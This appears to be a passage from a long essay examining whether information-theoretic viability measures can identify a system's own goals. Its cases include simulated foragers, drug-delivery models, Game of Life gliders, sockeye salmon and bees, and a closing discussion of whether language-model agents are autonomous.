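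The viability function is the proportion by which the agent reduces synchronisation, averaged over different values of σ. If the oscillators' synchronisation would be 0.4 without the agent and is 0.3 with it, the reduction is 25 per cent. The intervention adds noise to the agent's estimate of the neighbours' average. The only information the agent needs is whether an oscillator is ahead of or behind its neighbours, so it can use at most 1 bit per hop.

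Viability fell in a straight line as the noise removed information, and Sowinski and colleagues conclude that all the information was semantic. Each bit lost lowered viability by 0.171 units in networks where most oscillators have a similar number of links, and by 0.209 units in networks where a few have very many. The networks therefore differed in how much each bit contributed to viability, although Bartlett and colleagues describe the study as showing that the emergence of thresholds depends on network structure.

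The forager's geometry suggests why the network has no plateau. All food at the edge of the forager's range has the same critical angle. In the network, the amount of noise that causes a mistake depends on how far an oscillator is from its neighbours' average, so a little noise is enough for some oscillators and others need a lot. Averaging over the whole network would probably blur these different critical levels into a gradual decline.

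This agent also has nothing at stake, because it has no energy store, can't die, and keeps hopping whether or not the oscillators synchronise. The viability function therefore measures how well it does the job Sowinski and colleagues gave it.

### Synthetic cells and drug delivery

Engineers have also used the theory. In 2023 Ruzzante, Del Moro, Magarini and Stano applied it to synthetic cells, which are artificial compartments that carry out some of the functions of living cells. According to Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, work of this kind concerns synthetic cells that make a drug in response to signals from cancer cells. The semantic information is what the synthetic cell needs to complete this task. Brand and colleagues point out that the 2023 study doesn't consider how the cell and its surroundings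 continue to exchange information over time. A designer also chose the task, and making a drug for a patient need not help the synthetic cell to last.

Lekić and colleagues apply the theory to the delivery of a drug to a cancer cell. In their mathematical model, a source one micrometre from the centre of the cell releases drug particles for 20 milliseconds. Some break down on the way, and others bind to the cell's surface and get inside. The viability function is a standard dose-response curve:

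V = 1 / (1 + (C/C_th)¹⁰)

where C is the amount of drug inside the cell and C_th is the amount that halves its viability. At twice that amount, V is only about 0.001.

Lekić and colleagues intervene by changing how fast the source releases the drug, how fast the drug breaks down, or how easily it binds to and enters the cell. For each setting, they calculate the channel capacity, which is the most information per second that the release of particles could convey to the cell. They define semantic information as the smallest capacity that brings the cancer cell's viability to within 0.01 of the lowest level they could achieve. When they varied the release rate, this capacity was about 2.1 bits per second, at 2,909 particles per second. Increasing the rate to 4,000 reduced viability by only another 0.01.

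That could be useful for avoiding unnecessarily large doses. But changing the dose isn't scrambling, because it changes the amount of drug as well as the correlation. The plateau also comes directly from the dose-response curve, which is almost flat once the dose is well above C_th. A pharmacologist could therefore have read roughly the same result off the curve without measuring information in bits.

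The viability function describes whether the cancer cell survives, so in one sense the viability is the cell's own. But Lekić and colleagues chose the curve instead of deriving it from the cell's metabolism, and they want viability to be as low as possible, a therapeutic goal that belongs to the engineer. What they call semantic information helps to kill the cell, so its value to the cell would be negative.

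### The same calculation for a vacuum cleaner

In these studies, researchers calculated semantic information, or something close to it, for systems much more complicated than an agent with five locations. The calculation does not establish whether such a system has a goal of its own. Suppose a battery-powered robot vacuum cleaner looks for charging points in a large building. It can detect one from 4 metres away and connect from 1 metre, and it never corrects its course. By the forager's geometry, it needs 3.64 bits per sighting to be sure of recharging, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the robot wants to keep going for its own sake.

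The forager isn't obviously different from the robot. Its energy store is a single number, its body and sensor never wear out, and eating does nothing to rebuild them. According to the accounts of self-maintenance, it therefore lacks the organisation that would make its survival its own goal. For a real bacterium, the evidence for such a goal would come from its metabolism. A semantic threshold would then measure how much information the bacterium needs to achieve it.

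### Proposed laboratory tests

Bartlett and colleagues propose testing the theory with replicators, molecules that copy themselves. Chemists have already made some that are powered by light. The experiment would put a mixture of them in a flow reactor, a vessel with liquid constantly flowing through it, and alternate between weak green light and strong orange light. Each kind of light would favour a different replicator. Between these periods of growth, the mixture would drift back toward its normal balance. If it drifted at the right speed, it would still contain more of the replicator that the last light had favoured, and this excess would act as a memory of that light.

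The memory would be useful only if the last light helped to predict the next. Suppose green and orange are equally common and each is followed by the same colour nine times out of ten. The colours of successive periods then share about 0.53 bits of information, and the theory predicts that the replicators will grow faster in proportion to this amount. An experimenter could test this by putting the same green and orange periods in a random order. This would be much closer to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling than changing the dose of a drug is. However, the experiment would measure how fast the replicators multiply, not whether any survive. It was still a proposal in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone has run it since.

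The review also describes an experiment with a chemical garden, a mineral structure that grows in a solution. Researchers would use electrodes to apply a voltage that varied in increasingly complex patterns, then check whether activity inside the garden became more complex to match. A match alone would show only a correlation, so Bartlett and colleagues also require that processing information make the system more viable, for example by helping it get energy.

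A protocell that made its own parts would be a better test of intrinsic goals. Thomsen, Kolchinsky and Rasmussen (2024), in *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell*, describe a design that uses light to make fatty acids for its container, with the help of DNA that affects how fast this happens. They simulated the design because two essential processes, moving charge through the DNA and copying the DNA, did not yet work in the laboratory version. They calculated how rare the useful DNA sequences are but did not scramble any correlation between the protocell and its environment.

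## How much depends on the observer's choices?

To calculate a number with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, a scientist must first choose where the system ends and its environment begins, how long to wait before checking on the system, how likely each starting state is, and how to measure whether the system still exists. If a goal belongs to the system itself, it shouldn't appear or disappear when the scientist changes these choices.

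### Boundary, timescale and starting point

Suppose that some lizards each live in a separate desert valley and remember the way to water. Their memories have a high viability value, like those of the food-storing birds. But if we count each lizard and its valley as a single system, the link between the memory and the waterhole is inside the system. Swapping whole systems between surroundings then leaves the link intact, so its viability value falls to zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a similar measure could cover information that one part of a system has about another, but someone would still have to choose the parts.

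The timescale matters just as much. Suppose that half of the surviving lizards with the right memory die every two years, while half of those with a scrambled memory die every year. After a month, about 97 per cent of the first group and 94 per cent of the second are alive, so the memory seems to make little difference. After two years the figures are 50 and 25 per cent. After 20 years nearly all are dead in both groups, and the difference is only 0.1 percentage points. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend a timescale between 100 milliseconds, about our fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

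An agent's semantic information can depend on the starting distribution even when the rule for its behavior stays the same. A simulated agent that looks for food in five locations has 1.37 bits of semantic information when the food is equally likely to be anywhere. If the food were only ever at locations 2, 3 or 4, which the agent can reach immediately, it would have none. If the food were always at one end or the other, the agent would have 1 bit, and half of the agents would miss their food if we scrambled that information.

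### Four ways to measure existence

The viability function is the hardest choice to defend, because the same information can count as helpful under one function and harmful under another. Negative entropy, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use, can even be higher for a dead organism than for a living one. Suppose an organism has 1,024 equally likely states while it is alive but only one when it is dead. Its entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits if it is certainly alive and zero if it is certainly dead, so its viability is 10 bits higher when it is dead.

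This also gives the wrong answer about information. If the organism is alive with probability p, its entropy is

H = h(p) + 10p

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Suppose that some information raises its chance of survival from 50 to 90 per cent. Its entropy then rises from 1 + 5 = 6 bits to about 0.47 + 9 = 9.47 bits. The viability value of the information is therefore about −3.5 bits, although it saves four organisms in ten.

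We can change the sign of the information's value by describing the corpse in more detail. If being dead covers 2²⁰ equally likely arrangements instead of one, we add 20(1 − p) bits to the entropy. The entropy is then 16 bits without the information and about 11.5 bits with it, so the information's value is about +4.5 bits, even though the organism's behaviour hasn't changed. A full physical description would usually give the right sign, because there are normally far more ways for matter to be dead than alive, but few models include such a description.

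Negative entropy also does not depend on which states a system is in. If some process turned a human into a rhinoceros without raising the entropy, this measure would show no loss. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that whether this is a drawback depends partly on what we mean by self-maintenance.

The obvious alternative to entropy is the probability that the system is in its viability set. This gives the right answer in both cases, since a human who has become a rhinoceros is no longer in any human viability set. But someone first has to specify which states belong to the set, and entropy was attractive partly because it avoided that task.

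Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium:

D = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / π(x) ]

Here p(x) is the actual probability of state x and π(x) is its probability at equilibrium. D is proportional to the most work anyone could extract by letting the system settle to equilibrium with its surroundings at a single temperature. Suppose that at equilibrium the organism with 1,024 living states is dead with probability 0.99, and the other 0.01 is spread evenly over the living states. Then D is about 6.6 bits if the organism is alive and about 0.01 bits if it is dead, so D is higher for the living organism, as it should be. However, a system in contact with both a hot and a cold source may have no equilibrium distribution to compare it with. A convection cell is clearly out of equilibrium, but this formula can't measure how far.

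Sowinski and colleagues measured their simulated forager's viability by its expected lifetime. This measure doesn't require choosing a time at which to check for survival, but it can favour a different behaviour than the probability of being alive at a given time does. Suppose an animal lives for exactly 10 days if it stays in its burrow, while if it goes out it has an even chance of dying after one day and otherwise lives for 30. Going out gives the longer expected lifetime, 15.5 days, and the better chance of being alive on day 20, but staying in gives the better chance of being alive on day 5.

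| Viability function | What someone has to specify | Organism with only one dead state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | How finely to divide the states | Scores higher dead | Ignores which states the system is in |
| Probability of being viable | The viability set | Scores higher alive | The set is usually unknown |
| Distance from equilibrium | The equilibrium distribution | Scores higher alive, if death is near equilibrium | There may be no equilibrium distribution |
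| Expected lifetime | Which states count as death | Scores higher alive | Ignores how the risk is spread over time |

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, suggest two other measures: how much work it would take to return an agent to some target condition, or how much of a resource, such as carbon or phosphorus, it has gained or lost. They say the best choice depends on the scenario.

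### Who chooses the viability function?

In 2018, Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They recognised that this might seem to assign a goal to the system from outside, a fault they had found in other theories. But the 2025 review by Bartlett, Kolchinsky and colleagues describes the viability function as "an emergent property of the intrinsic dynamics" of an agent and its environment, and cites the 2018 paper in support.

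The two statements are compatible if the later one concerns only the function's value. Once we have chosen expected lifetime, for instance, the forager's dynamics and surroundings determine how long it lives. The statements conflict if the later one means that the dynamics also determine which function to use. Bartlett and colleagues offer two possible definitions, resisting equilibrium and avoiding a "death-like" attractor, but don't show how the dynamics would determine which one applies. The 2018 statement therefore seems more accurate.

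Kolchinsky and Wolpert had a better defence of their approach. They said that a viability function, unlike most utility functions, should apply to any physical system, whether a rock, a human or a galaxy. They also pointed out that an agent almost always has to keep existing to achieve anything else. A trader and a chess player have different aims, but both have to stay alive to pursue them. Choosing viability is therefore much less arbitrary than choosing a goal such as making money, though the scientist still has to choose it.

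They also hoped that it might be possible in principle to derive the function objectively, perhaps from a system's attractors. In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, the chemistry determines the two stable states and the tipping point between them, but it doesn't determine that one of those states is death. Defining death as a condition that a system can't leave works for many simple models, but it would wrongly count a caterpillar as dead when it becomes a butterfly, because it can't change back.

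### Finding agents automatically

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a way to remove the other choices. We could try every system boundary and timescale and pick those that give the most semantic information, or the highest viability value. We could choose the starting distribution in the same way. They suggest that the more semantic information something has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. A computer could then search a simulation, or data from another planet, for agents that nobody had already identified.

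One problem is that the best timescale depends on what we choose to maximise. For the lizards, the difference in survival that the memory makes is greatest at two years. The ratio of the two survival rates keeps growing, so using it would give no best timescale. If we used the amount of semantic information, every timescale would be equally good, because the memory makes some difference at all of them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the choice of measure to future work.

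Maximising the viability value would also favour large collections. The entropies of independent systems add, so the information that a thousand lizards have about their separate valleys is worth a thousand times as much as one lizard's information. The boundary with the highest value would therefore enclose all of the lizards, even if none of them had ever met. Dividing the value by the number of bits would remove this advantage, but the collection and the single lizard would then score equally.

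The method could also find agents where there are none. Suppose a bomb stores a random 20-bit code and explodes unless a nearby transmitter sends the same code. If we scrambled the link between the bomb and the transmitter, nearly every such bomb would explode, and if the link preserved only part of the code, some still would. The bomb therefore has 20 bits of semantic information, while the food-seeking agent has 1.37. But the bomb does nothing to maintain itself beyond comparing two numbers. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that high semantic information may not be sufficient for life, and the bomb example suggests that it isn't sufficient for agency either.

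Choosing the starting distribution by maximisation has a similar drawback. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the result as the conditions that a system is "best fit for" in an informational sense. Survival in those conditions would tend to depend on information as much as possible, but they needn't resemble the conditions the system actually lives in. A lizard would probably be better off surrounded by ponds, even though it wouldn't need to remember where water is.

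The search would also be enormous, because a world with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible systems, even before we consider timescales and ways of scrambling. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the boundary stays the same throughout, and leave growing systems for later work. But a bacterium is always taking in molecules and losing others, so a boundary around a fixed set of molecules would soon stop matching the bacterium.

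### A glider's own boundary

Randall Beer has tried to find a system's boundary by looking at how its parts depend on one another. He first described the glider in the Game of Life as an autopoietic system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), and *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) examines what the glider can survive. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are.

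Beer counts as part of a glider both the five on cells that an observer sees and the 17 off cells around them, which he treats as its boundary. He includes the off cells because turning some of them on would change the neighbour counts and might stop the glider from re-forming, and because their states depend in turn on the five on cells. The number 17 follows from the rule and the requirement that the pattern keep regenerating itself, so Beer didn't choose it.

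Beer then tried every possible pattern in the 24 cells just outside the glider's boundary. A glider alternates between two shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. Of the 16,777,216 patterns, the wedge survives 72,440 and the rocket survives 22,496. Some patterns that merely turn a wedge in a new direction destroy a rocket. Beer says that the glider's own organisation divides its surroundings into those that are "good" and "bad" for it.

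The glider's entropy also depends on how we count its states. A glider has 16 states if we include the direction it faces and whether it is left- or right-handed. Beer thinks there are arguably only two from the glider's own perspective, wedge and rocket, because nothing in the glider could detect the other differences. If all its states are equally likely, a living glider has an entropy of 4 bits with 16 states and 1 bit with two. Beer represents a destroyed glider by a single state, which has an entropy of zero. A destroyed glider would therefore score higher on negative entropy than a living one on either count.

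This method draws boundaries around things, but it doesn't determine which of those things have goals. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that blocks and blinkers also meet the conditions for autopoiesis. A block is a square of four cells that stay on, and a blinker is a row of three that alternates between horizontal and vertical. A block differs from a stone in that each of its cells would turn off at the next step without the others, but few people would say that the block is trying to stay square.

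The observer still plays a role. Beer explains that for Maturana and Varela, a system becomes a unit only when observers distinguish it from its background. Beer and colleagues conceded in 2024 that someone has to decide whether a glider that breaks up and immediately re-forms has survived. In a thesis, Gaul has since extended the theory to a wider class of cellular automata, including one in continuous space. A real cell, whose parts constantly drift and change, would be much harder to analyse.

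### One behaviour, many goals

Other researchers think it is a mistake to look for the one goal that a system really has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can take an "intentional stance" toward a system, predicting what it will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea and shows that many different goals can fit the same behaviour.

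One approach describes a system by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. It then pairs the system with an imagined *teleo-environment*, which responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a "success" signal that the system can't see. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy gives a higher probability of at least one success. If a system's policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, we may describe the system as if it believed it was in that environment and had success as its goal.

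Suppose that a bacterium senses sugar on its left or right and swims to that side. We could imagine an environment where its sensor is correct nine times out of ten and success means reaching the sugar. Following the sensor then succeeds with probability 0.9, choosing a side at random with probability 0.5, and going the opposite way with probability 0.1, so the bacterium's behaviour is optimal. But we could also imagine that a predator is waiting beside the sugar and that success means being eaten. The probabilities are the same, so the same behaviour is optimal for this goal too.

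An observer can always attribute a further goal to a deterministic system, meaning a system whose actions never involve chance. The observer can imagine an environment in which success requires the system to do exactly what it does, and any other action permanently rules out success. The system's policy is then the only optimal one. Even a stone can be given a goal this way, since lying still can be defined as success. McGregor and colleagues show that a policy can be uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. A system that acts at random can still have an optimal policy, but only one among others, as in an environment where its actions make no difference to success.

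Watching the system for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes we know how it would respond to every possible input. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether anyone could distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour alone, even in principle.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion about attempts to measure goals in AI systems. One method tests how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is trying to maximise something. In their example, a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same run fits all three. They argue that such a measure shows only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

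They also criticise attempts to find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the networks' goals depend on the observer, because the weights determine what each network does, and anyone could have compared the networks by running them on both tasks. The result does show that a goal can be hard to identify from a system's parts.

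### What an intrinsic account can reply

The best reply is that these arguments leave out the facts that an intrinsic account relies on. McGregor and colleagues deliberately ignore what is inside a system and what its environment is really like. But we can check whether a predator is near the bacterium, and we can examine its metabolism and find that it will stop without sugar. A robot that copied the bacterium's every move would have the same policy, but its body wouldn't fall apart in the same way if it missed the sugar.

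McGregor and colleagues allow for this reply. They take no position on whether a true agent must meet further conditions, and they accept that their framework can't determine which of the possible goals is the most natural to attribute. They also doubt that it is often useful to explain a system's behaviour by saying that it must do exactly what it does or fail. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument likewise targets measures based on behaviour or internal representations, not accounts based on what a system needs to exist.

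A defender can also accept that measuring viability involves choices. We have to choose whether to measure a mountain from sea level or from its base, but once we have chosen, its height is not up to us. Similarly, once we have specified the protocell's reactions and food supply, we can't choose whether it will recover. Some verdicts also hold under many different choices. The lizards' memories help them survive over any period from a few months to several years, whether we measure their chance of being alive or their expected lifetime. Verdicts that change easily with these choices, such as the hurricane's, deserve less confidence. A version of the mouse's problem remains, because we can ask whether a bacterium's goal is its own survival or that of its lineage.

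This reply shows that there are objective facts about what a system needs to survive, but not that survival is the system's goal. Suppose we replaced the viability function V with −V, so that a system "succeeded" by ceasing to exist. The viability value of its information would change sign, but the amount of semantic information would stay the same, because any scrambling that leaves V unchanged also leaves −V unchanged. So we can't use the causal test to determine whether a bacterium uses its information to live or to die.

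An organisational account can at least distinguish a bacterium from an object that decays without rebuilding anything, because the bacterium's enzymes and membrane keep rebuilding what it needs to stay alive.

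## What about goals that do not serve survival?

Swimming toward sugar helps keep a bacterium alive, but much of what other organisms do shortens their lives or has no effect on their survival. Some animals die from breeding or from defending a nest, and people smoke, play chess and risk their lives for strangers. If all intrinsic goals come from self-maintenance, each of these activities must be a mistake, or not really goal-directed, or a way of maintaining something other than the organism's own life.

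### Dying to breed, dying to sting

Breeding kills sockeye salmon. *Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes how the testes and ovaries grow much larger as the fish swim upriver. Hormones from these organs raise the level of corticosteroids, which release energy for breeding but also weaken the immune system. The liver, kidneys, heart and digestive tract deteriorate, and the fish die a week or two after spawning. When researchers castrated sockeye before they spawned, the maximum lifespan rose from 4.8 to 8.5 years.

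Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, call this programmed death, because the fish don't die directly of exhaustion and will die no matter how often they mate. By their count, only about 5,000 of the million named animal species breed only once. But they treat these species as one end of a continuum, since breeding tends to lower other animals' chance of survival too. Salmon are therefore an extreme case of a problem that almost any reproducing organism poses for a theory based on survival.

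When a honeybee stings, its whole sting apparatus can tear away from its body, which kills the bee. The detached sting delivers more venom, releases an alarm scent and can keep pulsating. *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period* notes that bumblebees lack this adaptation, so stinging doesn't have to be fatal. Worker honeybees typically have no offspring, but their inclusive fitness also counts the reproduction of their relatives. According to *Appetite for self-destruction*, natural selection favours self-sacrifice in such workers if it increases their inclusive fitness more than a safer defence would.

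*Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* points out that a bee that has lost its sting keeps harassing the intruder. By then the bee is outside its viability kernel, because nothing it can do will save it. Judged by survival, its remaining actions differ only in whether it dies slightly sooner or later. Yet the bee can still succeed or fail at driving the intruder off. The same seems true of a salmon that is already dying when it reaches its spawning ground, since it can still succeed or fail at spawning.

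The human cases are more varied. Smoking harms the smoker and doesn't obviously help their relatives. Play uses energy and can cause injuries. It might teach a young animal skills that help it survive later, but this is a less convincing explanation for a retired person playing chess. Someone who runs into a burning house to save a stranger may know that they will probably die, and can explain why they are doing it.

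### A memory that shortens life

To see how these cases affect the measurement of information, suppose a fish can either stay on the coast, where it spawns a little each season, or swim up its home river to spawn. We count only offspring that live until the next season, and assume they behave as their parents did.

| | Stays on the coast | Swims home |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the season | 0.9 | 0.1 |
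| Offspring per season | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average number of seasons lived | 10 | 1.1 |
| Growth in numbers per season | × 1.4 | × 2.1 |
| Number of fish after ten seasons, starting with one | 29 | 1,668 |

We add the survivors to the young to get the growth figures. A hundred fish that stay on the coast become 90 + 50 = 140 a season later, while a hundred that swim home become 10 + 200 = 210. Fish that swim home leave far more descendants, even though they live much shorter lives.

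Now suppose that each fish finds its river by remembering the smell of the water where it hatched. We scramble this information by swapping memories between fish from different coasts. A fish with the wrong memory never finds a matching smell, so it stays where it is. If viability is the chance of being alive after one season, the viability value of the memory is

ΔV = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8

Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret negative values as a sign that a system is behaving "pathologically", like a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Their interpretation would also apply to a fish that finds its way home. But if we measure growth instead of survival, the fish's memory has a value of +0.7.

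In real sockeye, maturation hormones cause death, so a fish that got lost would probably die anyway. The example attributes the death entirely to the memory to make the conflict easy to see. The castration experiment shows a similar conflict without invented numbers. Removing healthy sex organs greatly extended the fish's lives, so if survival were the only standard, we would have to say these organs were malfunctioning.

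### Whose survival?

Survival can remain the standard if it applies to something larger than the individual. Biologists often call a honeybee colony a "superorganism", and *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* describes the workers as its "somatic" support, comparable to the cells of a body. A bee that dies stinging a bear would then be like a white blood cell that dies fighting an infection.

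This works fairly well for honeybees, because we have independent evidence that a colony maintains itself. The workers feed the young and look after the nest, the queen produces new workers, and none of them would last long alone. But a worker also has her own metabolism, which on the organisational approach gives her a standard of success, just as a bacterium's does. Treating the colony as a self-maintaining system adds a second standard without removing the first, so we still need a reason to give the colony's standard priority when she stings.

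For salmon, the larger unit would have to be a family line. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno argued in 2011 that an organism and its offspring can belong to one self-maintaining organisation that extends across generations. The generations are continuous in that an egg begins as a living part of its mother. But sockeye parents die before their eggs hatch, so the young do nothing to maintain them. A line of salmon may therefore be only a series of self-maintaining organisms, rather than a self-maintaining system itself.

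We also risk choosing the unit after seeing the behaviour. We could say that a soldier's death serves a regiment, or even that smoking serves the tobacco industry. To avoid this, we would have to show that the larger unit maintains itself before we use it to explain what its members do. Even then, this reply would not cover someone who dies for a stranger, unless we counted both as parts of some larger system.

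### Growth instead of survival

Bartlett and colleagues list growth and replication alongside viability as intrinsic goals of living things. If growth is the standard, the fish that swims home is doing well. An established theory, the *fitness value of information*, describes how information contributes to growth.

Suppose three years in four are wet and the rest are dry. A plant produces some seeds that can live only in wet years and some that can live only in dry ones. Each seed that matches the year leaves four seeds, and the others die. If all the seeds were the wet type, the population would quadruple in wet years, but the first dry year would wipe it out. The best strategy is *bet-hedging*, which means producing both types.

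Let p(y) be the probability of a year of type y, and f(y) the share of seeds that suit it. Because growth multiplies from year to year, we average its logarithm. The long-run growth rate, in doublings per year, is

G = Σ p(y) log₂ [4 f(y)] = 2 + Σ p(y) log₂ f(y)

This is highest when the shares match the probabilities, so that f(y) = p(y). Three quarters of the seeds should then be of the wet type, and the growth rate is

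G = 2 − H(Y) ≈ 2 − 0.81 = 1.19

where H(Y) is the entropy of the weather. The population multiplies by about 2.28 in a typical year.

If the plant can respond to a cue Z, such as the temperature in the previous autumn, it can choose different shares for each value of the cue. The best growth rate becomes 2 − H(Y|Z), where H(Y|Z) is the entropy that remains once the cue is known. The cue therefore increases growth by

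H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Y;Z)

This is the mutual information between the cue and the weather. A perfect cue adds 0.81 doublings a year, and one that is right nine times out of ten in both wet and dry years adds about 0.41. With the less reliable cue, the plant should make 96 per cent of its seeds the wet type after a wet forecast, but only 75 per cent the dry type after a dry forecast, because dry years are less common.

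Bartlett and colleagues credit Kelly with first deriving bet-hedging from information theory, and suggest treating the fitness value of information as a special kind of semantic information. The link between bits and growth is much simpler than the link between bits and survival in most of the models. But what increases growth can reduce an individual's chance of survival. Without a cue, a seed of the dry type would die in three years out of four, and a seed of the wet type in only one. If each seed's goal were its own survival, none should be of the dry type.

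Growth also depends on conditions that have little to do with the individual. In the fish example, suppose crowding kills some of the young we counted before, so only a share c of them survive. Growth is then 0.9 + 0.5c for fish that stay on the coast and 0.1 + 2c for fish that swim home. Staying gives higher growth if c is less than about 0.53. At c = 0.3, the population that stays grows by 5 per cent a season, while the population that swims home shrinks by 30 per cent.

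An old puzzle in biology has a similar solution. An early model by Cole implied that a very small increase in the number of offspring would make breeding once better than breeding repeatedly, so most species should breed only once. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez explain that Charnov and Schaffer resolved the paradox by including different death rates for young and adults. In salmon, the long and dangerous migration makes a second breeding season unlikely anyway, so there is less benefit in saving energy for one.

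Long-run growth also depends on how much conditions vary. If all the young die in one season out of four, the fish on the coast still multiply by about 1.25 a season in the long run, because most adults survive the bad seasons, which makes their longer lives a form of bet-hedging. The number of fish that swim home falls by about 2 per cent a season, even though their average growth factor is higher.

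Growth can still be a good measure, but it needs a different justification from survival. The organisational argument was that a system must do certain things or cease to exist. A population that multiplies by 1.4 each season is already surviving, so this argument doesn't explain why multiplying by 2.1 would be better. Competition might explain it, since faster-growing lines tend to replace slower ones. But the standard would then come from natural selection, and the organisational approach was supposed to make that unnecessary. Growth also does little to explain goals such as playing chess or smoking.

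### Habits that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama look for other things that a person or animal might be maintaining. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water that carves it deeper. Performing a habit likewise strengthens the connections in the nerves and muscles that make it likely to recur. Suppose that a habit loses 1 unit of strength a day and gains 3 each time a person performs it. It will last only if the person performs it at least once every three days on average. This is the habit's condition of existence, and it may conflict with the person's. Smoking can meet this condition for decades while it damages the smoker's lungs.

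In 2014, Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot with habits of this kind. Its controller records how the robot's sensor readings and motor activity change, and tends to repeat those changes when the readings and activity are similar again. Repetition strengthens these records, and unused ones fade. A pattern of movement can therefore sustain itself without a reward for completing a task.

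It would be odd to say that a nervous tic has goals of its own, even though it is a self-sustaining habit. Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a proper subject. They think an identity appears only when many habits depend on one another. A musician's habits of practising, listening and performing might be an example, since giving up one could weaken the others. A network of habits like this has its own conditions of existence, and maintaining it is the general goal that more specific goals serve.

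They illustrate this with someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The person tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, changing the means each time while keeping the goal. The drink quenches thirst and is also part of how this person feels at ease with others. The person can have this goal even if ginger ale does nothing for their chances of survival.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example of error is a mistake babies make at around 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at location A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby often reaches for A again. The mistake is more likely if the adult has hidden the toy at A more often, which suggests that the earlier reaches formed a habit. They explain the mistake as a conflict between this habit, whose only goal is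 to repeat itself, and the goal of getting the toy.

This seems right about the baby, and it shows that we can identify an error without mentioning survival. But it is less clear that self-maintenance makes the baby's reach an error. Reaching for A is a mistake because the baby wants the toy and the toy is at B. It would still be a mistake even if getting the toy did nothing to maintain the baby's network of habits.

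The account is more useful for play, which could help maintain someone's identity as a chess player. However, almost anything people do regularly helps maintain their identity as someone who does it. To show that a habit supports the network, a researcher would have to prevent the habit and see whether other habits weakened.

Self-sacrifice is harder still to explain, because death destroys all of a person's habits at once. A firefighter who dies in a rescue may have acted in character, but doing so did not keep that character in existence. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, denies that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation "come what may", at least if we define the self narrowly. A wider self might include the people the firefighter saved. But this again enlarges the unit, and we would need a reason to include them other than that she died for them.

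### Is a shared precondition a goal?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert could accept that organisms have many goals besides survival, because part of their argument for measuring viability was that an agent almost always has to exist to achieve any other goal.

This is a good reason to measure survival when we don't know what else a system is trying to do, but it doesn't show that survival is a goal. A violinist and a surgeon both need working hands, but neither performs in order to keep them working. They may protect their hands carefully because damage would prevent them from doing what they care about. Survival could likewise be valuable to an organism as a means.

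If survival is valuable only as a means to reproduction, its value should end when the organism no longer needs it to reproduce. A salmon has to stay alive until it spawns, so information that helps it avoid seals at sea is useful. Once it has spawned, it has no reason, on this view, to go on living. This fits the salmon's behaviour much better than the idea that survival is its ultimate goal.

But if survival matters to the salmon because it allows the salmon to spawn, we still need to explain why spawning is a goal. An observer could assign that goal, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid that. If the goal comes from the salmon's own organisation, then self-maintenance is not the only source of intrinsic goals. The argument supports using survival as a rough guide to what matters to a system, but it doesn't show that goals originate in the need to survive.

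### Missiles and language models

A system can pursue a goal without maintaining itself. A guided missile, for example, corrects its course toward its target but does nothing to replace its fuel or repair its casing. It only has to stay intact until impact, which destroys it. The missile is not a counterexample to the claim that intrinsic goals come from self-maintenance, because someone else chose its target.

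Agents based on language models are much more flexible than missiles. They can divide a task into steps, use software tools and try another approach when one fails. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) nevertheless denies that language models are autonomous agents, using the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009.

They argue that a language model is not an individual in the required sense, because people build and maintain it. It is even unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include both the network that processes the text and the underlying hardware, which is unaffected by what it computes. They also argue that the model has no norms of its own, because its developers chose the standards used in training and a bad answer doesn't put it in danger of falling apart. Finally, they consider it mainly reactive, because a prompt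 starts it off. They accept that it partly meets this last condition, since it responds to its own earlier output, and that adding memory and tools brings it closer to meeting the condition fully.

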